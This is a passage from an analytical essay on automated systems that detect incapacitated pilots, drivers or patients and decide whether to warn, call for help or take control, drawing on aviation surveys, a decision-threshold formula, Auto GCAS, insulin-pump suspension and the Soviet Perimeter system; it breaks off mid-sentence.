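A harder test could catch more subtle cases. Hamann and colleagues describe a standard laboratory test that measures how fast people react to signals at random intervals. It is very sensitive to lapses of attention after lost sleep. A cockpit challenge could time the pilot's answer in the same way and flag a pilot who usually takes one second but now takes four. In another laboratory test, people see a series of letters and say whether each matches the one a fixed number of places earlier. That would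 test the working memory that the Queensland pilot seemed to be losing, but long sessions of it are themselves tiring. Hamann and colleagues caution against assuming that results from such simple tasks will hold in real cockpits. A harder test also distracts the pilot from flying, and more pilots who are fit to fly will fail it.

### Comparison with a second pilot

The EASA survey shows that pilots can judge a colleague's fitness to fly from many signs that a button cannot detect. Rutten and colleagues analysed 6,300 responses from pilots, collected in late 2023. When asked what had made them doubt a colleague's fitness, 3,369 mentioned closed eyes, 2,427 yawning, 2,060 a lack of response and 1,943 inappropriate actions or reactions. Smaller numbers mentioned irrational behaviour, sweating and pallor. A camera might detect closed eyes, and a challenge might reveal a lack of response, but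 recognising an inappropriate action requires knowing what the situation called for. Pilots can also ask a colleague about fatigue, and respondents had done so an average of 43 times in their careers.

Of the 4,161 respondents who described a type of incapacitation or impairment clearly enough to classify, 39% mentioned fatigue, the most common problem, and 28% mentioned gastroenteritis. Rutten and colleagues conclude that a system for detecting incapacitation in lone pilots should also recognise severe fatigue, although aviation rules usually treat the two separately.

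The survey is less reliable on how often incapacity happens. Its averages imply that a pilot takes control from a totally incapacitated colleague once every 10,000 flight hours. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* (Woodruff, Thatcher and colleagues, 2026) cites an FAA study of US airline pilots that found 0.058 medical incapacitations per 100,000 flight hours, or about one every 1.7 million hours. The survey's rate is about 170 times as high.

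Much of the gap between the pilots' reports and the FAA's figure probably comes from definitions, since the pilots counted fatigue and upset stomachs while the FAA counted only medical events that left someone unable to perform any flight duties. Some pilots may also have exaggerated (one respondent's answers implied a totally incapacitated colleague every 30 hours), and those who had seen an incident may have been more willing to take part. The FAA's figure also leaves out unreported events.

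How good a detector must be depends heavily on whether the definition of incapacitation includes subtle cases. Rutten and colleagues class a failure to detect incapacitation as "major", which under European rules means it may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. If that limit applies to undetected cases, total incapacitation is rare enough, at the FAA's rate, that an aircraft with no detector would already meet it. But the surveyed pilots reported taking control because of subtle incapacity once every 1,667 hours, so a detector would have to catch more than 98% of those cases to meet the limit.

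In *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) treat a sudden collapse as more serious, saying it might be a catastrophic failure because the pilot flying alone may be unable to wake the resting pilot. The usual limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. At the FAA's rate, a detector would have to catch about 99.8% of collapses to meet that limit if every undetected collapse counted as a catastrophic failure.

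They also judge that the sensors and algorithms for detecting incapacity are either unavailable or too unreliable, and that methods of detecting it from behaviour are still experimental. Because Ries Simons also worked on the EASA project, this doesn't independently confirm its findings. Woodruff and colleagues, who work for the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, are more optimistic about the technology but describe similar gaps. They found that existing research focuses on workload, fatigue and drowsiness instead of sudden illness, and that there are no certification standards for monitoring a pilot's condition. They propose combining sensors with flight data, the pilot's performance and the pilot's own reports. This makes sense because these sources have different weaknesses. For example, a pilot whose sunglasses defeat a camera can still press a button.

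The EASA project's simulator experiments did not test ways of detecting incapacity. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) reports that fatigue and boredom rose among five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator while one pilot flew alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. This suggests that a monitor would often be dealing with drowsy people, though the pilots had reported for the experiment at three in the morning, which must have contributed. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment in an A350 simulator in which crews dealt with a sick passenger and a hydraulic failure. In both experiments the pilot at the controls was conscious and could summon the other, so neither included the emergency that a detector is meant to catch.

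In June 2025 Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody could yet show that flying the cruise phase with one pilot was as safe as flying it with two. Their main reasons included the difficulty of detecting incapacity, especially when it is partial or subtle, the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken, and the lack of a colleague to check decisions. They did not conclude that such flights are unsafe. Aircraft manufacturers had said they would install monitoring systems but gave no details, so the researchers could not assess them. EASA accepted the conclusion, with current cockpits as the reference, and said its rule-making would focus on introducing new technology into two-pilot cockpits.

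### Too few real cases

A detector's false alarm rate is easy to measure because healthy pilots fly millions of hours, but its sensitivity is much harder to measure. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that its detector catches at least 95% of total incapacitations. Even if the detector never missed one, it would need to be tested on 59 real cases, since a detector that caught exactly 95% would still have about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). At the FAA's rate, 59 cases would take about 100 million flight hours, or roughly 250 years for an airline with 100 aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year.

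Those 59 cases would also be a mix of conditions. Success in detecting heart attacks is weak evidence that a system can detect seizures, so a manufacturer that wanted the same confidence for each condition would need 59 cases of each.

Researchers therefore use substitutes for real incapacity. They can safely make volunteers tired, which helps explain why fatigue detectors are more developed. They can also have someone act out a collapse, which is a fair test of an inactivity timer or a prompt that the person must answer. But an actor's pulse and brain activity stay normal, so acting cannot validate a sensor that measures either. A camera system trained on acted seizures may learn to recognize seizures as people imagine them rather than real ones.

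Real illness is hard to record even in people who are often ill. In *Focal seizures during simulated driving*, Nilsson, Zelenika Zeba and colleagues (2026) put 10 people with epilepsy in a driving simulator in a hospital for up to three hours each. The participants had had 6 to 200 seizures each in the previous two months, with a median of 40. The researchers, some of whom work for Volvo Cars, recorded only three definite seizures and one possible one, in three people. The longest lasted about 12 seconds.

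Among three people who had seizures while driving, neither their driving nor their eye movements reliably distinguished the seizures from normal driving. One person blinked less than usual during one seizure and more than usual during the next. The eye tracker failed for two of the three people, so a researcher counted their blinks and glances from video.

No automatic detector was running, so these results cannot be read as a sensitivity of zero out of four, and they provide no false-alarm rate. The seizures may not have impaired anyone's driving, and any impairment would have been hard to tell from ordinary mistakes, because only one of the 10 participants had ever held a driving licence. Nilsson and colleagues estimate that a dataset large enough for machine learning would take many hundreds of sessions, and suggest that research groups around the world pool their recordings.

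Two of the three people said they recognised that a seizure was starting and pulled over. Drivers who can recognise this could press a button to report that they feel ill. The button would not help in a sudden collapse, but Woodruff and colleagues also want pilots to be able to report their own condition, and they consider these reports most reliable in the early and middle stages of an impairment.

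EASA's plan to try new monitors on two-pilot flights would provide better evidence while keeping the second pilot as a safeguard. That pilot could check whether each alarm was right and, more importantly, report any incapacity the monitor missed. After a million flight hours, an airline would know the false-alarm rate well, but at the FAA's incapacitation rate it would expect only about one total incapacitation and might see none.

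## Weighing wrong takeovers against missed ones

Even a good detector gives only a probability that the person is incapacitated, so the designer has to choose how high that probability must be before the system takes control.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the person is incapacitated, V the loss that a takeover avoids if they are, and c the loss that it causes if they are not. A takeover has an expected benefit of pV and an expected cost of (1 − p)c, so the system should act when

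pV > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c / (c + V).

If the two mistakes were equally costly, the threshold would be 50%, but they rarely are. Take a light aircraft with one pilot, and suppose (all these numbers are invented) that everyone on board survives 5% of the time if nobody is in control, 99% of the time if autoland takes over, and 99.999% of the time if a capable pilot lands. Then

V = 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94

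c = 0.99999 − 0.99 = 0.00999

threshold = 0.00999 / (0.00999 + 0.94) ≈ 1%.

The system should therefore take over even when the pilot is probably fine. Autoland in the example is 1,000 times as likely to crash as a capable pilot, but leaving an unconscious pilot in control is much worse. The sum c + V is the whole gap between having a capable pilot and having none. Autoland closes all but about 1% of that gap, so the threshold is about 1%. Similar reasoning supports holding a last-resort system to a lower standard of reliability than equipment pilots use on every flight.

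The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | V | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.94 | 0.00999 | 1.1% |
| Capable pilots cancel nine in ten wrong takeovers before any harm | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| The same override, but incapacitated pilots cancel half of the takeovers they need | 0.47 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Autoland succeeds only 90% of the time | 0.85 | 0.09999 | 10.5% |

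A wrong takeover does little harm if the pilot can easily override it, so the system can act on weaker evidence. In this example, the easy override lowers the threshold for taking control even if confused pilots cancel half of the takeovers they need.

The last row shows the danger of overestimating the system's skill. Suppose autoland succeeds 90% of the time, but its designers set the threshold assuming 99%. It will take over from a pilot who has a 5% chance of being incapacitated. Leaving that pilot alone would give a 95% chance of survival, against 90% with autoland, so taking over would lose about five more aircraft in every 100 such cases.

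A larger overestimate of the system's skill removes the threshold. If the system's estimated success rate is higher than a capable pilot's, c is negative and the formula favours a takeover whether or not the pilot is incapacitated. The formula counts only accidents and gives no weight to the pilot's right to decide. A designer who wants takeovers to depend on incapacity therefore has to add that condition separately. The designer should also measure the system's skill with independent tests rather than rely on the system's own estimate.

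Those tests should also cover emergencies such as an engine failure, when a capable pilot may be too busy to answer. Autoland may perform much worse in these emergencies than on a calm day, so an average success rate would understate c in the cases where wrong takeovers are likely.

### Rare events and false alarms

The p in the formula is the probability of incapacity after the detector raises an alarm, and it depends heavily on how rare incapacity is. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) reports 39 incapacitations in 85.7 million flight hours between 1993 and 1998, or about 0.45 per million hours.

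Suppose a detector catches every case and raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 hours. In a million hours it would raise 100 false alarms and 0.45 true ones:

P(incapacitated | alarm) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 100) ≈ 0.45%.

About one alarm in 220 would be real, below even the 1% threshold in the original example. If autoland took over at every alarm, it would save 0.42 aircraft per million hours (0.45 × 0.94) and lose about one (100 × 0.00999).

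A single challenge changes this completely. Suppose that 99.9% of capable pilots answer it and no incapacitated pilot does. Of the 100 false alarms, only 0.1 would remain:

P(incapacitated | alarm and silence) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.1) ≈ 82%.

About four in five of the remaining alarms would be real. The system would still save 0.42 aircraft per million hours, ignoring any harm from the delay, and would now lose only 0.001.

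The calculation assumes that a pilot who sets off a false alarm is as likely to answer as any other capable pilot, which may not be true in an emergency. If only 90% of these pilots answered, ten false alarms would remain and the probability of incapacitation would be about 4%. That probability would still justify autoland in the original example, but about 22 of every 23 takeovers would be wrong.

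Confused pilots may also answer. If half of the incapacitated pilots did, the system would miss half the real cases.

With an easy override, the threshold in the table falls to 0.1%, so the first alarm alone would be enough to justify a takeover. More than 200 wrong takeovers for each correct one would then be acceptable under the formula, if the pilots could cancel nearly all of the wrong ones. Asking the pilots first would still be better unless there was no time for them to answer.

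### How often pilots and drivers are incapacitated

The rate of 0.45 per million hours is based on only 39 cases, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.6. DeJohn and colleagues counted hours flown by aircraft, and each aircraft had at least two pilots, so the rate for any one pilot was at most about half as high. Adding their 11 cases of impairment, in which pilots could still perform some duties, raises the rate to 0.58 per million aircraft hours. *Endogenous Risk Factors of Cardiovascular Diseases (CVDs) in Military Professionals* gives a wider range of 0.10 to 0.77 per million pilot flight hours for military and commercial flying, including partial incapacitation.

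Only some of the 39 pilots collapsed. Nine lost consciousness, six had seizures and five had heart problems, four of which were fatal. But three had kidney stones or similar complaints, two had painful gas that expanded with altitude, and one got hydraulic fluid in his eye during a preflight inspection. Many of these pilots could have reported the problem themselves. The rate of sudden collapse, which most needs an automatic response, is therefore lower than 0.45.

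The rate of sudden incapacitation also rises steeply with age. Using deaths and hospital admissions in the general population, adjusted for pilots' better health, Rutten and colleagues estimate that sudden and complete incapacitation occurs 0.001 to 0.06 times per million hours in pilots under 45, and 0.06 to 1.04 times in those aged 55 to 64. An alarm from the same detector would therefore be stronger evidence of incapacitation in a 60-year-old pilot than in a 30-year-old one.

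Airline incapacitation rates are a poor guide to lone private pilots, who undergo less rigorous medical checks and have no colleague to notice the early signs of illness or lack of oxygen. If their rate were, hypothetically, five times as high, the detector in the example would raise 2.25 true alarms for every 100 false ones. The chance of incapacity after an alarm would then be 2.2%, above the 1% threshold even without a challenge.

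Accident studies of private flying measure the share of accidents involving incapacitation rather than a comparable hourly rate, because a lone pilot who falls ill and recovers may never report it. In *An Analysis of In-Flight Impairment and Incapacitation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents*, Taneja and Wiegmann reviewed 2,696 fatal US accidents from 1990 to 1998 in general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. They found some form of impairment, incapacitation or physiological cause in 216 of them, or 8%. That category is much broader than sudden collapse, so 8% is an upper limit on the share of those accidents that collapse explains.

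The consequences also differ between lone pilots and crews. None of the 39 airline incapacitations led to an accident. The two accidents in the study came from impairments. In one, the captain misjudged the aircraft's height because of his contact lenses, and in the other, the crew was exhausted. The ATSB analysed Australian records from 1975 to March 2006 and found 98 cases of pilot incapacitation. Most happened in airline operations, but all ten fatal accidents involved a pilot flying alone.

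A second pilot reduces V because someone can still fly the aircraft when the first is incapacitated. DeJohn and colleagues describe 800 simulator exercises in which the pilot at the controls became subtly incapacitated at a critical moment. Observers thought only two would have ended in a crash. A 99% reliable autoland would do worse than those crews, so V would be negative and no probability of incapacity would justify taking over from both pilots.

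But those crews knew an incapacitation was coming. In Harper's 1971 study, a quarter of the sessions ended in a simulated crash. Crews protested, "We wouldn't let it happen in a real airplane." If they were wrong about that, V would be 0.24 and the threshold about 4%. Neither figure applies when both pilots are incapacitated together, as on the Learjet.

For drivers, too, the available figures are mostly shares of crashes. *The Contribution of Medical Conditions to Passenger Vehicle Crashes Using NMVCCS Data* (Hanna, 2010) reports that a medical emergency preceded the crash for 1.3% of drivers in a US survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007. The survey covered crashes serious enough for emergency medical services to attend. *Reality of traffic injuries attributable to preceding decreased level of consciousness* cites a Japanese estimate that illness causes between 0.4% and 3.4% of traffic accidents.

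The share is higher among fatal crashes. In Finland, sudden illness was the immediate cause of 10.3% of them, according to research cited in *Factors Influencing Multi-vehicle Collisions Following Sudden Fatal Health Problems in Drivers*. One likely reason is that an unconscious driver doesn't brake. The same paper cites a study in which 73.5% of drivers with fatal heart, aortic or brain disease could not brake or steer to avoid a collision.

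These figures leave out much of what a driver monitor would detect. The Japanese estimate excludes drivers who dozed off or were drunk. The Day's *Most lane drifting crashes result from distraction, unconsciousness, and medical issues* reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body. The study attributed 47% of crashes in which a vehicle drifted out of its lane to "physical issues", and 57% of those that killed or seriously injured someone. Drifting is typical of inattentive or sleeping drivers, so these percentages don't apply to crashes in general, but they suggest that a car's alarm would more often be correct if "incapacitated" includes being asleep.

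A car whose driver is incapacitated is also less certain to crash than an aircraft with no one able to fly it. Among professional drivers who suddenly fell ill at the wheel, 64.7% lost control and crashed. In a study of people who had strokes while driving, 49.4% could not continue driving but only 12.9% crashed, so many presumably managed to stop. V is therefore smaller for a car and the threshold is higher, unless the system can distinguish a driver who has collapsed from one who can still pull over.

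### When to wait

The threshold formula compares acting now with never acting. A real system can also ask again, which makes it more certain but uses up time. Let a be the probability that a capable person answers a challenge in time, and d the part of V that the delay destroys if the person is incapacitated. Assume again that an incapacitated person never answers. Waiting prevents a wrong takeover whenever a capable person answers, and costs d whenever the person is incapacitated, so a system that is otherwise ready to take over should first ask when

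(1 − p)ac > pd.

In the aircraft example, p is 0.45% after the first alarm. The left side is about 0.0099, and the right side cannot exceed 0.0042 even if the delay eliminates the entire benefit of autoland, so the first challenge is always worth making.

After one unanswered challenge, p is 82% and the calculation is much closer. A second challenge, if it is as informative as the first, is worthwhile only if the delay lowers an incapacitated pilot's chance of survival by less than about 0.2 percentage points. In level cruise with the autopilot on and normal cabin pressure, waiting another 15 seconds would probably lower it by less than that, but just before landing, the aircraft might hit the ground before the 15 seconds were up.

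A car usually has less time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after an alarm on a motorway there is a 50% chance that the driver is unconscious, and that an unnecessary emergency stop has a 2% chance of causing a serious crash. Suppose also that each second of delay makes a needed stop five percentage points less likely to prevent a serious crash. A three-second challenge that 99% of capable drivers answer would prevent 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.01 serious crashes per alarm by avoiding unnecessary stops. The delay would cause 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, more than seven times as many.

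If the car can hold its lane and keep its distance while it waits, each second might add only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. The expected loss from the three-second wait would then be 0.0015, and asking would be worthwhile. A vehicle that can stay safe for a short time without its driver can therefore wait for much stronger evidence before doing anything drastic.

The choice between warning and acting also affects how long a system can wait. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a car could misread the traffic less often if it delayed its judgement until the last moment. This works better for automatic braking than for a warning, because a late warning leaves the driver too little time to react. An unconscious driver won't react at all, so spending time on warnings helps only if the lack of response shows that the driver is incapacitated.

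Some evidence arrives sooner than other evidence. Woodruff and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots breathed too little oxygen. The pilots' blood oxygen fell and their heart rates rose within two or three minutes, but they did not report symptoms for about eight. A system that waited for the pilot's own report would therefore lose at least five minutes. Woodruff and colleagues also point out that the time available must cover both detection and response. If an aircraft needs 20 seconds to recover from a descent, a correct alarm 15 seconds before impact is too late.

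Delay can also kill the incapacitated person even when the vehicle is in no danger. An aircraft with hours of fuel can safely stay in the air while the system repeats its questions, but a pilot in cardiac arrest can't wait that long. In earlier research cited by the Japanese study of drivers, eight of 17 people whose hearts stopped while they were driving had a good outcome six months later. For such patients, calling for help early may matter as much as controlling the vehicle. A system can often call for help on weaker evidence than a takeover requires, because an unnecessary call does less harm than an unnecessary landing.

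### Costs outside the formula

The aircraft example covers only the survival of the people on board, but a takeover also affects people outside. In the Japanese study, 36 of 68 vehicles veered towards the side with oncoming traffic after the driver's sudden illness, and 17 hit other vehicles. The study selected drivers who had been in collisions, so these numbers do not show how often an ill driver endangers others. Wrong takeovers can also hurt people outside, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. An unnecessary autoland can close a runway and force other aircraft to change course.

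Both V and c should include these people. A driver who dislikes interventions might reasonably accept more risk to herself to have fewer of them, but she can't accept that risk on behalf of a family in the oncoming lane. This is a reason not to let the driver alone set the threshold, even though she is the car's principal.

Lost trust is harder to put into the formula because one wrong takeover affects later journeys. At one false alarm per 10,000 hours, a private pilot who flies 100 hours a year would expect one every 100 years. But 10,000 such pilots would have about 100 false alarms a year, and if each led to an unnecessary landing, other owners would soon hear about them. If the system challenges the pilot to respond before it takes over, most of these alarms are almost harmless, since the pilot presses a button and carries on.

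People who stop trusting a system may switch it off. A system that detects every incapacitation but is off in half the fleet detects fewer than one that detects 60% of them and stays on everywhere. The users who get the most alarms have the most reason to disable the system, and some of them will be the drowsy or ill people who need it most. A designer who sets the threshold by the formula alone, as if every owner will leave the system on, may therefore set it too low.

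The opposite problem is too much trust in the system. A pilot who feels unwell might fly anyway because autoland is there, or a tired driver might set off because the car will stop if she falls asleep. A rescue system adds to the reasons some pilots already have for flying when ill. In the survey by Rutten and colleagues, some respondents had felt unwell before starting work but continued, citing company pressure or poor local medical services.

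Aviation medicine already relies deliberately on rescue. European rules allow some pilots with medical conditions to fly only with a qualified co-pilot. Under the "1% rule", a common guideline, regulators can accept a pilot whose risk of medical incapacitation is up to 1% a year. The rule assumes that a second pilot reduces the resulting danger by a factor of 1,000. Accepting this extra risk lets more people work as pilots, and the rules limit who may take it.

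Reliance on the system matters less when the rescue is more effective. In the aircraft example, autoland cuts the chance that an incapacitation is fatal from 95% to 1%, so incapacitations would have to become 95 times as common to cancel the benefit. If the system detected only 90% of cases, a ninefold increase would be enough. If a car's emergency stop prevented only half of the deaths from drivers falling asleep, a doubling would be enough, which is much easier to imagine.

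These calculations cover only the danger the system is built to address. A pilot who flies tired because autoland would take over if they collapsed is also more likely to make mistakes while awake. In one accident DeJohn and colleagues describe, the captain of a cargo DC-8 had been awake for 40 of the previous 66 hours and the first officer for 47. The captain stalled the aircraft in a turn on approach and failed to recover. A system that took over only when the pilots stopped responding would probably have had no reason to act before the stall.

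## Choosing how much control to take and how to give it back

Once the evidence of incapacity passes the threshold, a system still has to choose how to respond. Most systems have several possible responses, although the threshold formula treated a takeover as a single fixed action. These responses form a ladder, ordered by how much control they take.

| Response | Example | Works only if |
|---|---|---|
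| Warn | A horn sounds in the cockpit | the person can still react |
| Call another person | An alarm wakes a resting pilot | someone fit is close enough |
| Hold steady | The autopilot keeps the aircraft's height and course | nothing ahead requires a change |
| Stop | A car halts and switches on its hazard lights | stopping is safe in that place |
| Finish the task | Autoland flies to an airport and lands | the machine can do the whole task |

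Sounding a horn unnecessarily annoys a capable pilot for a second, but landing the plane unnecessarily replaces the pilot's skill with the machine's. Mistakes usually do more harm with each step up in control, so the higher steps need stronger evidence.

A system can also take several steps at once. Rutten and colleagues describe what an airliner would have to do if the only pilot at the controls collapsed during the cruise. It would wake the resting pilot, who might need several minutes to reach the cockpit, and hold a safe flight path in the meantime. It would also have to handle emergencies that required action before the pilot arrived, by descending after a loss of cabin pressure, steering away from an imminent collision or putting out an engine fire.

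A sensible rule is for the system to take the smallest action that removes the danger. This limits the harm if the system has misjudged the person, and it leaves more for the person to decide after recovering. The size of an action depends on how much it changes and how hard it is to undo, not on how many commands it takes. In the engine fire, for example, shutting down an engine takes one command, but shutting down the wrong one could be disastrous and impossible to reverse.

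Stopping can be more dangerous than continuing, even when it requires the system to take less control. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in a tunnel may block a lane where other drivers have little room to avoid it. If the exit is 300 metres ahead and the car can steer reliably, driving there slowly takes more control but is safer. Similarly, a hospital pump may be delivering noradrenaline, a drug that keeps up the blood pressure of critically ill patients. If no nurse answers its alarm, stopping the drug could kill the patient within minutes, so the pump should continue the prescribed dose while the alarm summons someone else.

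These cases are consistent with the rule, because stopping doesn't make people safe if it creates a new danger. So a designer has to work out the safe default for each task and place, and that default can change during the task. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave both copies unusable, though it could have stopped safely a minute earlier.

### Acting on the danger

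A designer can avoid most of the need to judge the person's condition by making the system respond to the danger itself. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on US fighters does this. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because a hard turn has drained blood from their brains, they have lost track of which way is up, or they are concentrating on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and it entered service in 2014.

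Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot acts at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The autopilot takes over when it does because a conscious, oriented pilot would already have reacted, according to Aviation Today (2018). Inactivity is still evidence about the pilot's condition, but the system doesn't need to determine whether the pilot has fainted or is looking the wrong way.

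*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's design priorities in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and, last, avoid a collision, which is the system's purpose. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions, explains what this ranking means in practice. The system disables itself if it cannot verify its orientation readings, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground. It does nothing if it cannot establish that a collision is imminent.

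This ranking accepts some missed takeovers to prevent wrong ones, whereas the hypothetical autoland in the threshold example took control at a 1% chance of incapacity. The two differ partly because an unwanted 5-G pull-up can ruin a combat manoeuvre, and partly because fighter pilots can switch Auto GCAS off if it annoys them.

Earlier systems relied on warnings. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of these systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings. The developers of Auto GCAS measured what pilots would consider a nuisance. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

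The developers expressed the results in time, whereas earlier efforts had used height above the ground. They looked for the point in a dive after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last moment at which the aircraft's best recovery would still clear the ground. Suppose it is two seconds. A system that acts one second before the last moment would not pre-empt a capable pilot, and would leave a one-second margin for errors in its map and sensors. If those errors could add up to three seconds, no setting would be both safe and free of nuisance activations.

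Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because of its lack of false alarms. The pilots also liked two arrows on the cockpit display that move together as an automatic recovery approaches. But a pilot could use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than before, and Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively. Test pilots who have repeatedly watched the system work may trust it more than other pilots.

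Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. With 95% confidence, this puts the failure rate below about 0.2% in conditions like those of the tests.

In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system and said that it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL had earlier counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, including a save in July 2020. The US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reports.

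The F-16 count leaves out the F-22, whose simpler version of the system keeps the aircraft above a minimum altitude set by the pilot. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits this version with three saves between 2016 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In one of the disputed cases, a disoriented pilot was descending towards the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute. The system sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered without an automatic manoeuvre. Whether this counts as a save depends on a judgement about whether the pilot would have recovered without the alert. If the Safety Center is right, an alert, the lowest step on the ladder, was enough to prevent a crash.

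Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot whether or not the pilot is fit to take it. This works for pilots who faint in a hard turn because they usually wake within half a minute. Lockheed Martin describes a student who lost consciousness in an F-16 during training. The system rolled the wings level and started to pull up, and the student woke in time to pull harder. The pilots of the Learjet that crashed in 1999 would not have woken. A similar system might have delayed the crash, but the jet was out of fuel and nobody on board could land it. When incapacity lasts longer than the immediate danger, the system has to assess whether the person is fit to take control, because someone or something must finish the flight.

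### Suspending insulin

Some insulin pumps also act on the danger, in this case low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia). People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and many wear a pump that supplies it. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, which leads to confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. It is especially dangerous at night, when the wearer may sleep through an alarm.

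An insulin pump with a low-glucose suspend function stops delivering insulin and sounds an alarm when a sensor under the skin measures glucose below a set level. A wearer who wakes can eat something and restart the insulin. If the wearer doesn't respond, the pump stays off for up to two hours and then restarts by itself.

Bergenstal and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested the function in 247 people who had type 1 diabetes and a record of night-time hypoglycaemia. For three months, 121 randomly chosen participants used a pump and sensor with the function, and the other 126 used the same equipment without it. The main measure combined how low glucose fell during night-time episodes with how long it stayed low. It averaged 980 mg/dL × minutes with the function and 1,568 without it, a reduction of 37.5%. Night-time episodes fell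 from 2.2 to 1.5 per person per week.

The interruptions did not noticeably worsen participants' overall glucose control. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, changed by similar amounts in both groups. Four people had severe hypoglycaemia, all in the group without the function, but four cases are too few to establish a difference. The participants were unusually prone to low glucose at night, so an average pump user would probably benefit less. Medtronic, which makes the pump, funded the trial.

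The pump stayed off for the full two hours at night on 1,438 occasions. Glucose then averaged 92.6 mg/dL, which is normal, but the standard deviation of 40.7 implies some wearers were still low. Stopping the pump cannot raise glucose directly, and insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, so an unconscious wearer may still need another person's help.

The two-hour limit matters because going without insulin for many hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. If a faulty sensor triggers the suspension, the wearer loses at most two hours of insulin before the pump restarts. Nobody in the trial developed ketoacidosis. Because a wrong suspension is brief and does little harm, the pump can act without waiting for an answer.

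### Passing authority to other people

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the possibility that a nuclear attack would kill its leaders or cut them off. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. In this account, Perimeter went into service in 1985 and transferred authority only if three conditions held:

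- the leadership had activated the system during a crisis
- sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory
- communication with the military command had failed.

Authority to retaliate then passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

A loss of communication was not enough on its own, since a broken cable could also cause it. The leaders also had to give authorisation in advance, and people made the final decision. But officers in a sealed bunker would have had little evidence beyond the sensor readings and the dead communication lines. A human decision adds less protection when the person making it cannot independently check the machine.

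The threshold formula suits Perimeter poorly. A wrong launch could start a nuclear war, while a correct one would come too late to save the people the attack had already killed. The argument for the system depends on its effects before any attack. It might deter an enemy who hoped to destroy the Soviet leadership, but only if the enemy knew about it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret. Yarynich argued that it also made leaders less likely to launch on a false warning, because they could wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible after an attack.

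Historians still dispute whether the Soviet Union ever had a fully automatic version of Perimeter. Yarynich said the authorities considered one and rejected it. In interviews that John Hines and colleagues published in *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described an automatic launch system, while Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said the military leadership had turned such a design down. It is also unclear how free the duty officers would have been to refuse to launch. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but outsiders cannot verify how it works now.

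### Who may cancel

When a system takes over wrongly, the person it displaced is often the only one who can quickly correct the mistake. But if a capable person can use an override under stress, a confused person can use it too. Rutten and colleagues note that pilots with subtle incapacitation may be unaware of it or deny that anything is wrong, so such a pilot might confidently cancel a takeover.

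A one-press override, such as autoland's, carries this risk. The system can reduce it by continuing to monitor the pilot after the override. If the pilot cancels the takeover and then ignores the next challenge, the system would take control again a minute later. This monitoring gives little protection close to the ground, where there may be no time for another challenge.

Alternatively, the system could require proof of fitness, such as entering a new altitude and reading it back. Suppose, hypothetically, that with a one-press override capable pilots cancel 90% of wrong takeovers, and incapacitated pilots cancel 50% of the takeovers they need. A test lowers these figures to 60% and 10%. With the values from the original aircraft example (V = 0.94 and c = 0.00999), the test saves more lives if

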